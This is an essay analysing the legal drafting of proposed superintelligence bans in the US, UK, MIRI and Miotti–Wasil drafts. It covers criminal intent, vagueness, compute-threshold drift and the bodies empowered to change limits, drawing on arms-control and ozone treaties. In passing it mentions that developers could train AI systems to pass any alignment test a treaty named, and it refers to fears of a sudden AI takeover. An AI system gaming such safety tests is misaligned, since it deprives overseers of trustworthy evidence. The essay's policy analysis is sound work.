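The company behind the record run wants only a better assistant. English courts can also find intent if the accused knew that a result was virtually certain, but the company's engineers do not know what their model will be able to do. A ban that required intent or knowledge would therefore not cover superintelligence built by accident, which is the case that worries MIRI most.

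A legislature could drop the mental element, so that anyone who built a superintelligence would be guilty, even without knowing it. American courts are reluctant to read serious crimes this way. Harold Staples owned a rifle that had been altered to fire automatically, which made it an unregistered machine gun, but he said he did not know it could do so. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that he knew. The Court gave the possible ten-year sentence as one reason for requiring that knowledge. A developer who never noticed a model's ability would be in much the same position as Staples. Congress can impose liability without fault if it says so clearly, but then people who could not have known what they were building could avoid the crime only by leaving the field.

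The penalties in the Sanders-Casar bill are heavier than the one Staples faced. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Ganglani, 2026) describes as dissolution by a court. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office compares the prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But American law on atomic weapons punishes people who knowingly take part, and superintelligence, unlike a bomb, could be the unintended result of trying to build an office assistant.

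The one-page summary doesn't mention any required state of mind. The bill itself is less harsh, since its criminal penalties apply to intentional and reckless violations, according to Reason. An engineer who took every sensible precaution should therefore not face prison. But if a court could dissolve a company without finding even recklessness, it would punish thousands of employees who had no say in the project.

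Recklessness, roughly the conscious taking of an unjustified risk, fits the record training run better than intent does. Prosecutors would have plenty of evidence. For example, Scher and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, who has put the risk of a civilisation-wide catastrophe at between 10% and 25%. A defence lawyer would answer that Amodei was talking about AI in general, not one training run. Executives would also stop giving such estimates, which would deprive everyone else of useful information about the risk.

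### The offences in the UK bill

ControlAI's draft has several offences with different mental elements.

| Act | What prosecutors must prove about the mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Working to develop superintelligence, or to facilitate its development | Intention or reckless disregard | Life imprisonment; for companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| Deploying or operating a superintelligence | Intention | The same |
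| Automated AI research | Intention to do the research | The same |
| Ignoring the prescribed precautions | Nothing, but a reasonable excuse is enough to avoid guilt | A fine set by regulations |
| Concealing information from the government | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison |

A company with a turnover of £60 billion could face a fine of £6 billion. If it carried on, the court could add about £8 million a day. For individuals, the judge must consider how senior they were and what they did to reduce the risk.

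The first offence covers anyone who intentionally engages in "activities designed to develop" a superintelligence, even if they have no realistic chance of building one. The enthusiast with the laptop would therefore be guilty of the full crime, not just an attempt.

The draft also makes intent easier to prove. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill, such as hacking, automatically counts as work designed to facilitate superintelligence, so prosecutors would only have to show that the engineers meant to make the model better at hacking. This would cover a developer who avoided the word "superintelligence". It would also expose to prosecution a security firm that trains a model to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weak points. The model would also learn to gain unauthorised access, and the firm's good purpose is no defence.

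Reckless disregard requires a substantial risk that the work would develop or facilitate superintelligence. The accused must also have either failed to consider that risk properly or gone ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would not have. A company therefore cannot avoid a finding of reckless disregard by refusing to think about the risk.

Two presumptions help the prosecution. If the work materially improved a precursor skill, the court presumes that the risk was substantial. If the developer ignored a prescribed precaution connected with the risk, that establishes recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary. The court must also consider any extra precautions, but not those meant to manage a superintelligence rather than prevent one, so a large alignment programme would do little to help a company's defence.

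A record-sized general model would almost certainly be better at hacking than the last one, so the first presumption would apply. The second would not apply if the company had followed every prescribed precaution. The verdict would then depend on whether a reasonable company would have gone ahead with the run. A jury could easily decide either way, and the company would have to commit its money without knowing whether the run was legal.

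Individuals have a defence if they can show that they did not intend to take part in anything that might amount to an offence, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A technician who maintained the cooling system might succeed with this defence, but the head of research probably could not. The company cannot use it.

The draft contains at least one cross-referencing error that would matter in court. The clause that sets the penalty for ignoring precautions refers to section 13(7), which requires the Home Secretary to review an assessment, instead of section 13(9), which contains the offence. Read literally, the draft provides no penalty for developers who ignore precautions.

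### The MIRI draft's assumption about aims

Under Article II of the MIRI draft, AI development that exceeds the agreement's limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to aim at superintelligence. If inspectors find a secret run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they need to prove only that it exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP and that nobody had authorised it. Without this clause, they would have to prove what the run's managers hoped to create, and the managers would claim they were building a better chatbot. Inspectors can check the size of the run against the number of chips, the running time and the electricity bill.

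The assumption would often be wrong about people's intentions. If the protein laboratory started training without waiting for its exception, the agreement would treat it as trying to build a machine able to destroy humanity. Any inspector who looked at the data would see that it wasn't, but the laboratory could not rebut the assumption under the agreement's wording.

This is easier to accept between governments than in a criminal court. States have no presumption of innocence, and the clause lets the other parties respond quickly without first arguing about motives. But the response could be severe. Scher and colleagues list sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, disruption of the project, so a government would first want to be sure that the target was not a pharmaceutical laboratory.

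A country that copied the clause into its criminal law would have more trouble. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a homicide conviction because the judge had told the jury that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The jury might have thought that the prosecution no longer had to prove intent. Ten years earlier, the court had overturned a conviction of the psychologist Timothy Leary under a statute that let juries infer from possession of marijuana that the defendant knew it had been illegally imported. The evidence did not show that most people who possessed marijuana knew this. Most companies that broke a compute limit would probably want a better product, so an assumption that they were trying to build superintelligence looks weak by the same standard.

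European human rights law is more flexible. In *Salabiaku v. France* (1988), the European Court of Human Rights accepted presumptions against an accused person if they stay within reasonable limits and leave room for a defence. British judges have sometimes softened such rules. In *R v Lambert* (2001), most of the Law Lords thought that a man accused of a drug offence that carried a possible life sentence should only have to raise evidence that he did not know what was in his bag, and the prosecution would then have to disprove his claim. A court might well treat the individual defence in ControlAI's draft the same way.

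Legislators could avoid the problem by making the excess computation a crime in itself. Since 1967 it has been an offence in Britain to drive with more than a set amount of alcohol in the blood. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the driver was impaired, and a conviction does not establish it. An AI law could likewise punish anyone who knowingly trained a model with more computation than the limit without permission. The sentence should be lower than for deliberately building a superintelligence, because a conviction would not establish that the defendant had tried to build one.

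Both versions require something that can be counted. Neither would help against the university group, which does not exceed any limit on computation, or the automated laboratory, which does not train large models.

### Fair notice and "a broad range of domains"

Under the US Constitution, a court can declare a criminal law void if it is so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it prohibits, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to decide what it prohibits.

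*Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926) concerned an Oklahoma law that required contractors on public works to pay at least the "current rate" of wages in the "locality". Employers paid different rates, and nobody could say where a locality ended. The Supreme Court held the wording too vague to support a criminal penalty. The Sanders-Casar summary is vague in much the same way. Human cognitive performance varies even more than wages, and "a broad range of domains or tasks" has no boundary.

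People who have studied the American proposal disagree about what it covers. Ganglani thinks that no current model meets its definition of superintelligence, while others read the announcement as a ban on anything that matches human performance. The precursor clause is also unclear about what it means to "greatly accelerate" AI research. Reason reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic's models improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI used in the research. Lawyers could still argue about whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research.

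More recently, in *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a federal sentencing law as too vague. The clause lengthened the sentences of people with earlier convictions for crimes that posed "a serious potential risk" of injury. Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. The Court rejected the argument that a vague clause is valid as long as some conduct clearly falls within it. The American bill covers traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, so a court would also have to estimate a risk from something imaginary. The bill's list of six traits reduces the guesswork if courts treat the list as complete.

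Resistbot's September 2026 petition, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as arguing that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act.

American drug law supports the first half of this. Since 1986 it has treated a new drug as illegal if, among other things, its chemical structure is "substantially similar" to that of a banned one and people are meant to consume it. Chemists testify on both sides, and a seller can get 20 years, the same maximum as in the AI bill. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge but required proof that the seller knew either that the drug was illegal or what it was and which features made it illegal. Antitrust law is another example.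 In 1913 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade, observing that people's fates often depend on correctly judging a matter of degree.

Expert interpretation works less well when the experts have no shared standard. In *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down a Pennsylvania rule on how doctors had to perform an abortion if the fetus was, or might be, viable. Doctors could honestly disagree about viability, and the rule seemed to allow a doctor to be convicted despite having judged in good faith. Chemists can at least draw two molecules and compare them, but AI researchers do not agree on a list of cognitive domains, so their dispute over a model would be more like the doctors'.

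The recklessness requirement makes the American bill easier to defend, since courts are more tolerant of vague wording when prosecutors must prove fault. "A broad range of domains" would still be at serious risk of being struck down for vagueness if a prosecutor used it against a company with a borderline model. Stan's paraphrase, "most domains or tasks", sets a proportion but does not list the domains or tasks to be counted. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness, though they can interpret it narrowly or declare it incompatible with human rights law.

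### "Specifically designed" and "nuclear explosion"

Treaty drafters have more freedom, and two arms control treaties used it in opposite ways. The 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons covers weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if they have other combat functions. A soldier who accidentally blinds somebody with a laser rangefinder does not violate it. The protocol also sets a threshold for the injury, which is eyesight worse than 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision has to be 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 200 feet.

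The wording works for blinding lasers because engineers know whether they are designing a laser to blind people. Hardly any AI company designs a system to overpower humanity, so a ban on AI "specifically designed" to do so would not prohibit the record run. The phrase is more useful for banning particular functions. The automated laboratory's engineers know they are designing a system to do AI research, and their plans and code would show it.

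The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion. During the negotiations, nuclear powers wanted to keep very small tests and suggested limits from a few pounds of TNT equivalent to a hundred tons or more. A definition would have had to settle which experiments remained lawful, and would have given weapons laboratories a limit they could test up to. The negotiators left it out on the understanding, at least in Washington, that the treaty allowed no nuclear yield at all.

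In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that Russia was probably not keeping to the zero-yield standard under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Russia denied this. It is also unclear whether the treaty covers laboratory fusion. In December 2022 an American laser facility released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a small capsule, about as much as three quarters of a kilogram of TNT. The United States does not regard such experiments as nuclear explosions, but the treaty does not define the term. The treaty has not entered into force, because several countries whose ratification is required, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

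An AI treaty that left "superintelligence" undefined would give companies no exact threshold to stay just below. But governments could disagree about whether an AI system was superintelligent even after months of testing, whereas physicists nearly always agree on what counts as a nuclear explosion, and seismometers can detect all but the smallest underground ones. An undefined word would also be useless as a basis for sending anyone to prison. A treaty could leave the word undefined in the ban that binds governments, while requiring each government to criminalize specific acts, such as knowingly training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ FLOP without permission.

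## Bodies with the power to move the line

A law against training a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP would be clear at first, but the limit would protect people less each year as training methods improved. Lists of forbidden skills and techniques would go out of date too. Legislatures and treaty conferences rarely act fast enough to keep up. As Scher and colleagues note, members have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Every draft ban therefore leaves part of the definition to a smaller or quicker body. That body could also weaken the ban, or extend it to things the legislature never meant to prohibit.

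### What each body may change

The MIRI draft gives its Coalition Technical Body the power to change the rules fastest. This body answers to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The council appoints a Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and can recall them. Ordinarily, the technical body proposes changes to technical definitions and inspection rules, and either government can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that inspectors must monitor, and the boundaries of restricted research without anyone else's approval. These emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless both governments approve them.

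The draft does not specify whether the Director-General may reissue a lapsed order with small changes. Another clause gives each government a veto over the technical body's decisions, so a single government might be able to cancel an emergency order on its first day.

Members of the Miotti–Wasil treaty would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the compute limits, on the treaty's assumption that dangerous AI will need less computation over time. The treaty does not specify what majority can change a limit. Members would also negotiate to set up an agency to take over the job.

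In ControlAI's draft for the UK, the Home Secretary can add precursor skills, resources and research objectives by regulation, but only a new Act could change the definition of superintelligence. Both Houses of Parliament must vote to approve a new skill. The drafters seem to have intended the same for a new research objective, but the clause refers to the wrong subsection. As written, the clause would let a new objective become law unless either House voted to annul it, and the Commons last annulled a regulation in 1979. The drafters should correct this, since working on a listed objective can lead to life imprisonment.

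The Home Secretary can also give a company an emergency direction if one of its systems is approaching a dangerous level in a precursor skill. The direction moves the line only for that company, and can stop its work for up to six months even if the company has broken no rule. To renew the direction, the Home Secretary must give Parliament reasons.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, the new department would write the rules for advanced AI with scientific advice from a board, according to Roll Call. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary mentions no power to change the definition of superintelligence or the 10²⁵ line that triggers the pause, so changing either would probably take an Act of Congress.

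The European Commission already has explicit power to change a compute threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to amend the 10²⁵ line when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example when algorithms or hardware become more efficient. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, then has three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also designate a single model below the line, for instance after a warning from its scientific panel.

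| Text | What the body may change | How fast | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, emergency power | Compute limits, cluster size, research boundaries | At once, for 30 days | The US or China after 30 days, perhaps sooner |
| MIRI draft, ordinary changes | Technical definitions, inspection rules | No set time | The US or China |
| Miotti–Wasil treaty | Compute limits | At a yearly meeting | Unspecified |
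| UK draft, regulations | Precursors and precautions | Usually weeks or months | Either House of Parliament |
| UK draft, emergency direction | What one company may do | At once, for up to six months | A court, if the direction is unlawful |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Rules for advanced AI | Often a year or more for federal rules | Congress or a court |
| EU AI Act | The 10²⁵ line | Three to six months after the Commission acts | The European Parliament or the Council |

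A body with the power to move a line might not use it. By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to changing its outdated threshold. It would also probably raise the threshold, to keep its attention on the most advanced models, whereas the threshold in a ban that uses the same unit has to be lowered.

### How far a line drifts between reviews

A fixed line lets through more effective compute as methods improve. With the threefold yearly gain that MIRI assumes, a line reviewed once a year drifts up to threefold before the next review. If officials can change it within 30 days, the drift is

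3^(30/365) ≈ 1.09

or about 9%. The table adds a lower and a higher estimate of the yearly gain.

| Time between changes | 1.57-fold gain a year | 3-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4% | 9% | 21% |
| 6 months | 25% | 73% | 3.2-fold |
| 1 year | 57% | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| 3 years | 3.9-fold | 27-fold | 1,000-fold |

The MIRI draft's review conferences would take place every three years, too rarely to keep its limits current.

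A drafter can allow for improvements in training methods by setting a lower limit at the start. If the limit is reviewed annually, it would have to be about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP to keep every lawful run below the equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP with today's methods. With monthly reviews, 9.1 × 10²³ would be low enough. Developers can therefore benefit from a regulator that updates the limit often, because it can allow larger runs while giving the same protection.

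The law could also lower the limit automatically, by about 9% a month. Companies could then work out next year's limit, and nobody could lobby an official to delay the change. But the limit would be wrong if the drafters had misjudged how fast efficiency would grow. After 12 months, it would be 3.3 times too high if efficiency had grown tenfold, and almost twice as strict as necessary if efficiency had grown only 1.57-fold.

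No automatic schedule could allow for a discovery like the university group's. If the group published its hundredfold saving, the Director-General could cut the limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² the same day, but inspectors could not adapt so quickly. Sixteen H100s, which anyone may keep unmonitored, would reach the new limit in about a week instead of two years. To restore the two years, the hardware limit would also have to fall a hundredfold, to less than a fifth of one chip. Even for the original hardware limit of 16 chips, the draft gives countries 120 days to find and register their clusters, four times as long as an emergency order lasts.

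Officials also have to notice when efficiency improves. The MIRI draft lets the technical body test models from monitored training runs to see how much ability a given amount of computation produces. Those runs are allowed to use only approved techniques, so the tests would miss a better method that somebody was using secretly.

### How the chemical and ozone treaties change their rules

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes ordinary amendments very difficult. More than half of all members must vote for an amendment, none may vote against it, and those that voted for it must then ratify it. Changes to the lists of chemicals follow a simpler procedure:

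1. A member sends a proposal to the Director-General of the OPCW, who has 60 days to assess its consequences.
2. The OPCW's own Executive Council, which has 41 members, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
4. It takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces the approval, unless members choose another date.

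If no one objects, this takes about a year. A single objection sends the proposal to the members' next conference, which can approve it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails.

The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the Novichok agents in October 2018, seven months after the Salisbury poisoning. The council recommended their proposal in January 2019, but Russia objected, so it went to the conference. Members adopted it in November 2019, together with a Russian proposal, and the changes took effect in June 2020. The process took about 20 months, and at MIRI's assumed rate, a compute limit would drift roughly sixfold in that time.

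The delay mattered less for chemicals, because the general-purpose criterion already covered Novichoks. In an AI treaty, the general ban on superintelligence would have to provide that coverage during a delay, and inspectors would find it much harder to apply than a numerical threshold.

The OPCW also has a Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent experts, who advise the Director-General but cannot change the lists. Some governments probably knew more about Novichoks than the board did when it failed to verify the published claims. In a leaked 2009 cable, the US State Department told its diplomats to avoid any substantive discussion of them. An AI board would have the same difficulty if companies and intelligence agencies withheld their best evidence of algorithmic progress.

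The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has a stronger procedure. Members can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered through an "adjustment", which binds every member without new ratification. Members must receive the proposal six months before the meeting. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The adjustment normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice.

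The original protocol would only have halved the use of chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by about 1999. Adjustments in 1990 and 1992 required developed countries to phase them out completely by 1996. But adding a new chemical takes a full amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members agreed in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases, but the United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022.

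An AI treaty could divide changes the same way. Members could lower a compute limit by adjustment, but a new kind of restriction, such as a cap on inference, would need ratification. Countries might accept this arrangement more readily than a body that could extend the treaty to new activities by itself.

The ozone treaty has three expert panels, on science, environmental effects, and technology and economics, which report at least every four years. The treaty works partly because these experts can measure ozone in the atmosphere and test substitutes for a banned chemical. An AI panel would instead have to estimate how efficient a method is in training runs too large for anyone to carry out legally. Published estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency already range from a factor of 1.6 to a factor of 60.

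### Tightening, loosening and deadlock

A legislature that fears lobbying could allow its regulator only to tighten the rules. The US Clean Air Act has a provision like this. If the members of the Montreal Protocol adopt a faster phase-out, the Environmental Protection Agency must speed up its own schedule, but it does not have to slow down if they adopt a slower one. A similar AI law would leave any loosening to Congress.

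A regulator that could never relax a rule would be unable to correct its mistakes. If officials banned a training technique because of a test result that later proved wrong, companies would have to wait for Congress to act, and after several such errors Congress might abolish the whole system. A reasonable compromise would let officials tighten rules within days but loosen them only after publishing evidence and waiting several months.

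The MIRI draft's emergency clause doesn't explicitly rule out loosening a limit, although it is hard to imagine how failing to raise one could create a security risk. Its treatment of deadlock is a greater weakness. If either government refuses to approve an emergency order, the old limit returns after 30 days. If a discovery had made training a hundred times more efficient, the old limit of 10²⁴ would then allow training that used to take 10²⁶. A government whose own laboratories wanted to use the new method would have a reason to refuse.

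Someone who fears a sudden takeover might reverse the default, so that the stricter limit stays until both governments agree to drop it. The World Trade Organization uses such a rule for its dispute rulings, which members adopt unless all of them, including the country that won, agree not to. But one official, with the support of one government, could then halt the other's AI industry indefinitely. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to sign an agreement that allowed this.

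A country can block a body without voting against its decisions. The United States did this in the same organisation by refusing to agree to new members for its appeals court, which could no longer take new cases after December 2019. In the MIRI draft, both governments must agree on a Director-General. If they did not agree, there might be nobody to hold the emergency power. The draft could prevent this by letting a deputy take over automatically until they agreed.

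Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus also protects the agreement against short-term pressure to relax it, but this works only while at least one of the two governments wants a strict limit. If both decided to resume the race, no other country could stop them from raising the limits. In their notes, Scher and colleagues write that major revisions need substantial support from the agreement's parties, but under Article XIV an amendment takes effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees, and the council may have only two members. Everyone else can make recommendations and attend the review conferences.

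### Industry and political influence

Most of the people who best understand how to train a large model work, or used to work, for companies that a ban would restrict. A board could misjudge a technique without their expertise, but it might be reluctant to restrict the technique if they filled its seats. The ozone treaty's technology panel has always included many industry experts, because it needs to know which substitutes work in practice.

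Exceptions are easier to lobby for than changes to the limits themselves. Developed countries had to stop using the pesticide methyl bromide in 2005, except for uses that members approved as critical. American strawberry growers kept receiving exemptions until 2016. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for activities "deemed safe by the Director-General", so AI companies would have a strong incentive to describe their largest projects as medical research.

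Politicians can also put pressure on experts. In 2009 the British Home Secretary dismissed David Nutt, chair of the government's advisory council on drugs, after Nutt argued publicly that alcohol and tobacco were more harmful than several illegal drugs. ControlAI's draft requires the Home Secretary to consider the best scientific evidence but sets up no independent board to provide it. The draft does require a six-monthly review of the published reasons for the precautions developers must take. Outside scientists could use those reasons to challenge a decision.

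Officials may also become too attached to a ban, especially if their careers depend on it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that "overzealous actors" could impose misguided restrictions with little benefit, and they see slower review by the two governments as the safeguard. The risk of such restrictions is the best argument for letting emergency orders expire, but it has to be weighed against the danger that expiry would restore an obsolete limit.

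### Fair notice and limits on delegation

Suppose inspectors have approved a company's training run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the Director-General lowers the limit to 5 × 10²³ when the run is two thirds complete. The company has already used 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which was lawful at the time. The MIRI draft has no rule for runs already under way, but the technical body can order a pause to a whole class of runs. It would be fairer to order a pause first and punish a company only if it knew of the order and continued.

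American courts have let an official create temporary crimes. A 1984 law allowed the Attorney General to ban a new drug for up to a year, with a possible six-month extension, to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety" while officials went through the slower procedure for a permanent ban. Daniel and Lyrissa Touby, convicted of making a drug called Euphoria, argued that Congress could not give away its power to define crimes. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the law limited when and how the Attorney General could act.

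An emergency power over compute limits could follow this model, with stated grounds and an expiry date. However, the drug law required the Attorney General to publish a notice 30 days before a ban took effect. That notice period alone would let the line drift by another 9%, or leave a month in which anybody could use a newly discovered method.

It is harder to give an international body this power. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that American judges could not enforce a decision by the ozone treaty's members about methyl bromide exemptions, partly because doing so would raise constitutional questions about letting an international body make American law. An order from MIRI's Director-General might therefore bind the United States as a country without binding an American company. Congress could authorise a domestic agency to adopt each new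 number within days, and Parliament could give a British minister the same power.

Under European law, the legislature must decide the essential elements of a law itself and may let the Commission change only the rest. Letting the Commission adjust a number that triggers a risk assessment easily fits this rule. But if the same number determined whether an entire industry could operate, a company could argue that it was an essential element.

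### Who may lift the ban

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions besides a long record of success in alignment research. Experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored development project. Leaders might also require answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. The agreement's articles include none of these conditions. The agreement lasts indefinitely, but the Executive Council could remove its restrictions by consensus, regardless of the evidence.

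One argument for leaving the conditions out is that nobody yet knows what convincing evidence of alignment would look like, and developers could train their systems to pass any test the treaty named. But without conditions, other countries could not easily tell whether the two governments were acting on evidence or giving in to commercial pressure. As a compromise, the treaty could require an independent panel to publish its judgement before the council votes. The Statement on Superintelligence also asks for strong public support, which a vote of two governments would not demonstrate.

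The Miotti–Wasil treaty would let its agency lift the compute limit after finding compelling evidence that it could safely build and deploy superintelligence. The agency would also research powerful AI and how to control it, so it would be judging its own work. Members could avoid this conflict by giving the research and the decision to separate bodies.

Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the temporary pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would end once the department had its staff and rules, even if researchers had not shown that advanced AI had become any safer. The ban on superintelligence is permanent, so only Congress could lift it. In Britain, Parliament could repeal ControlAI's bill by an ordinary majority.

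Whoever decides whether to move the line will have evidence mainly from systems weaker than superintelligence. One approach is to raise the compute limit tenfold, study the resulting models for a few years, and raise it again only if those models behave well. This would suit people who expect gradual progress, but not those who expect an abrupt change.

Governments might also lift the ban because it was failing. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence against the risk of ending the agreement and building it themselves. Inaction could slowly have a similar effect, because a limit that nobody lowers allows more capable systems every year without anyone deciding that they are safe.
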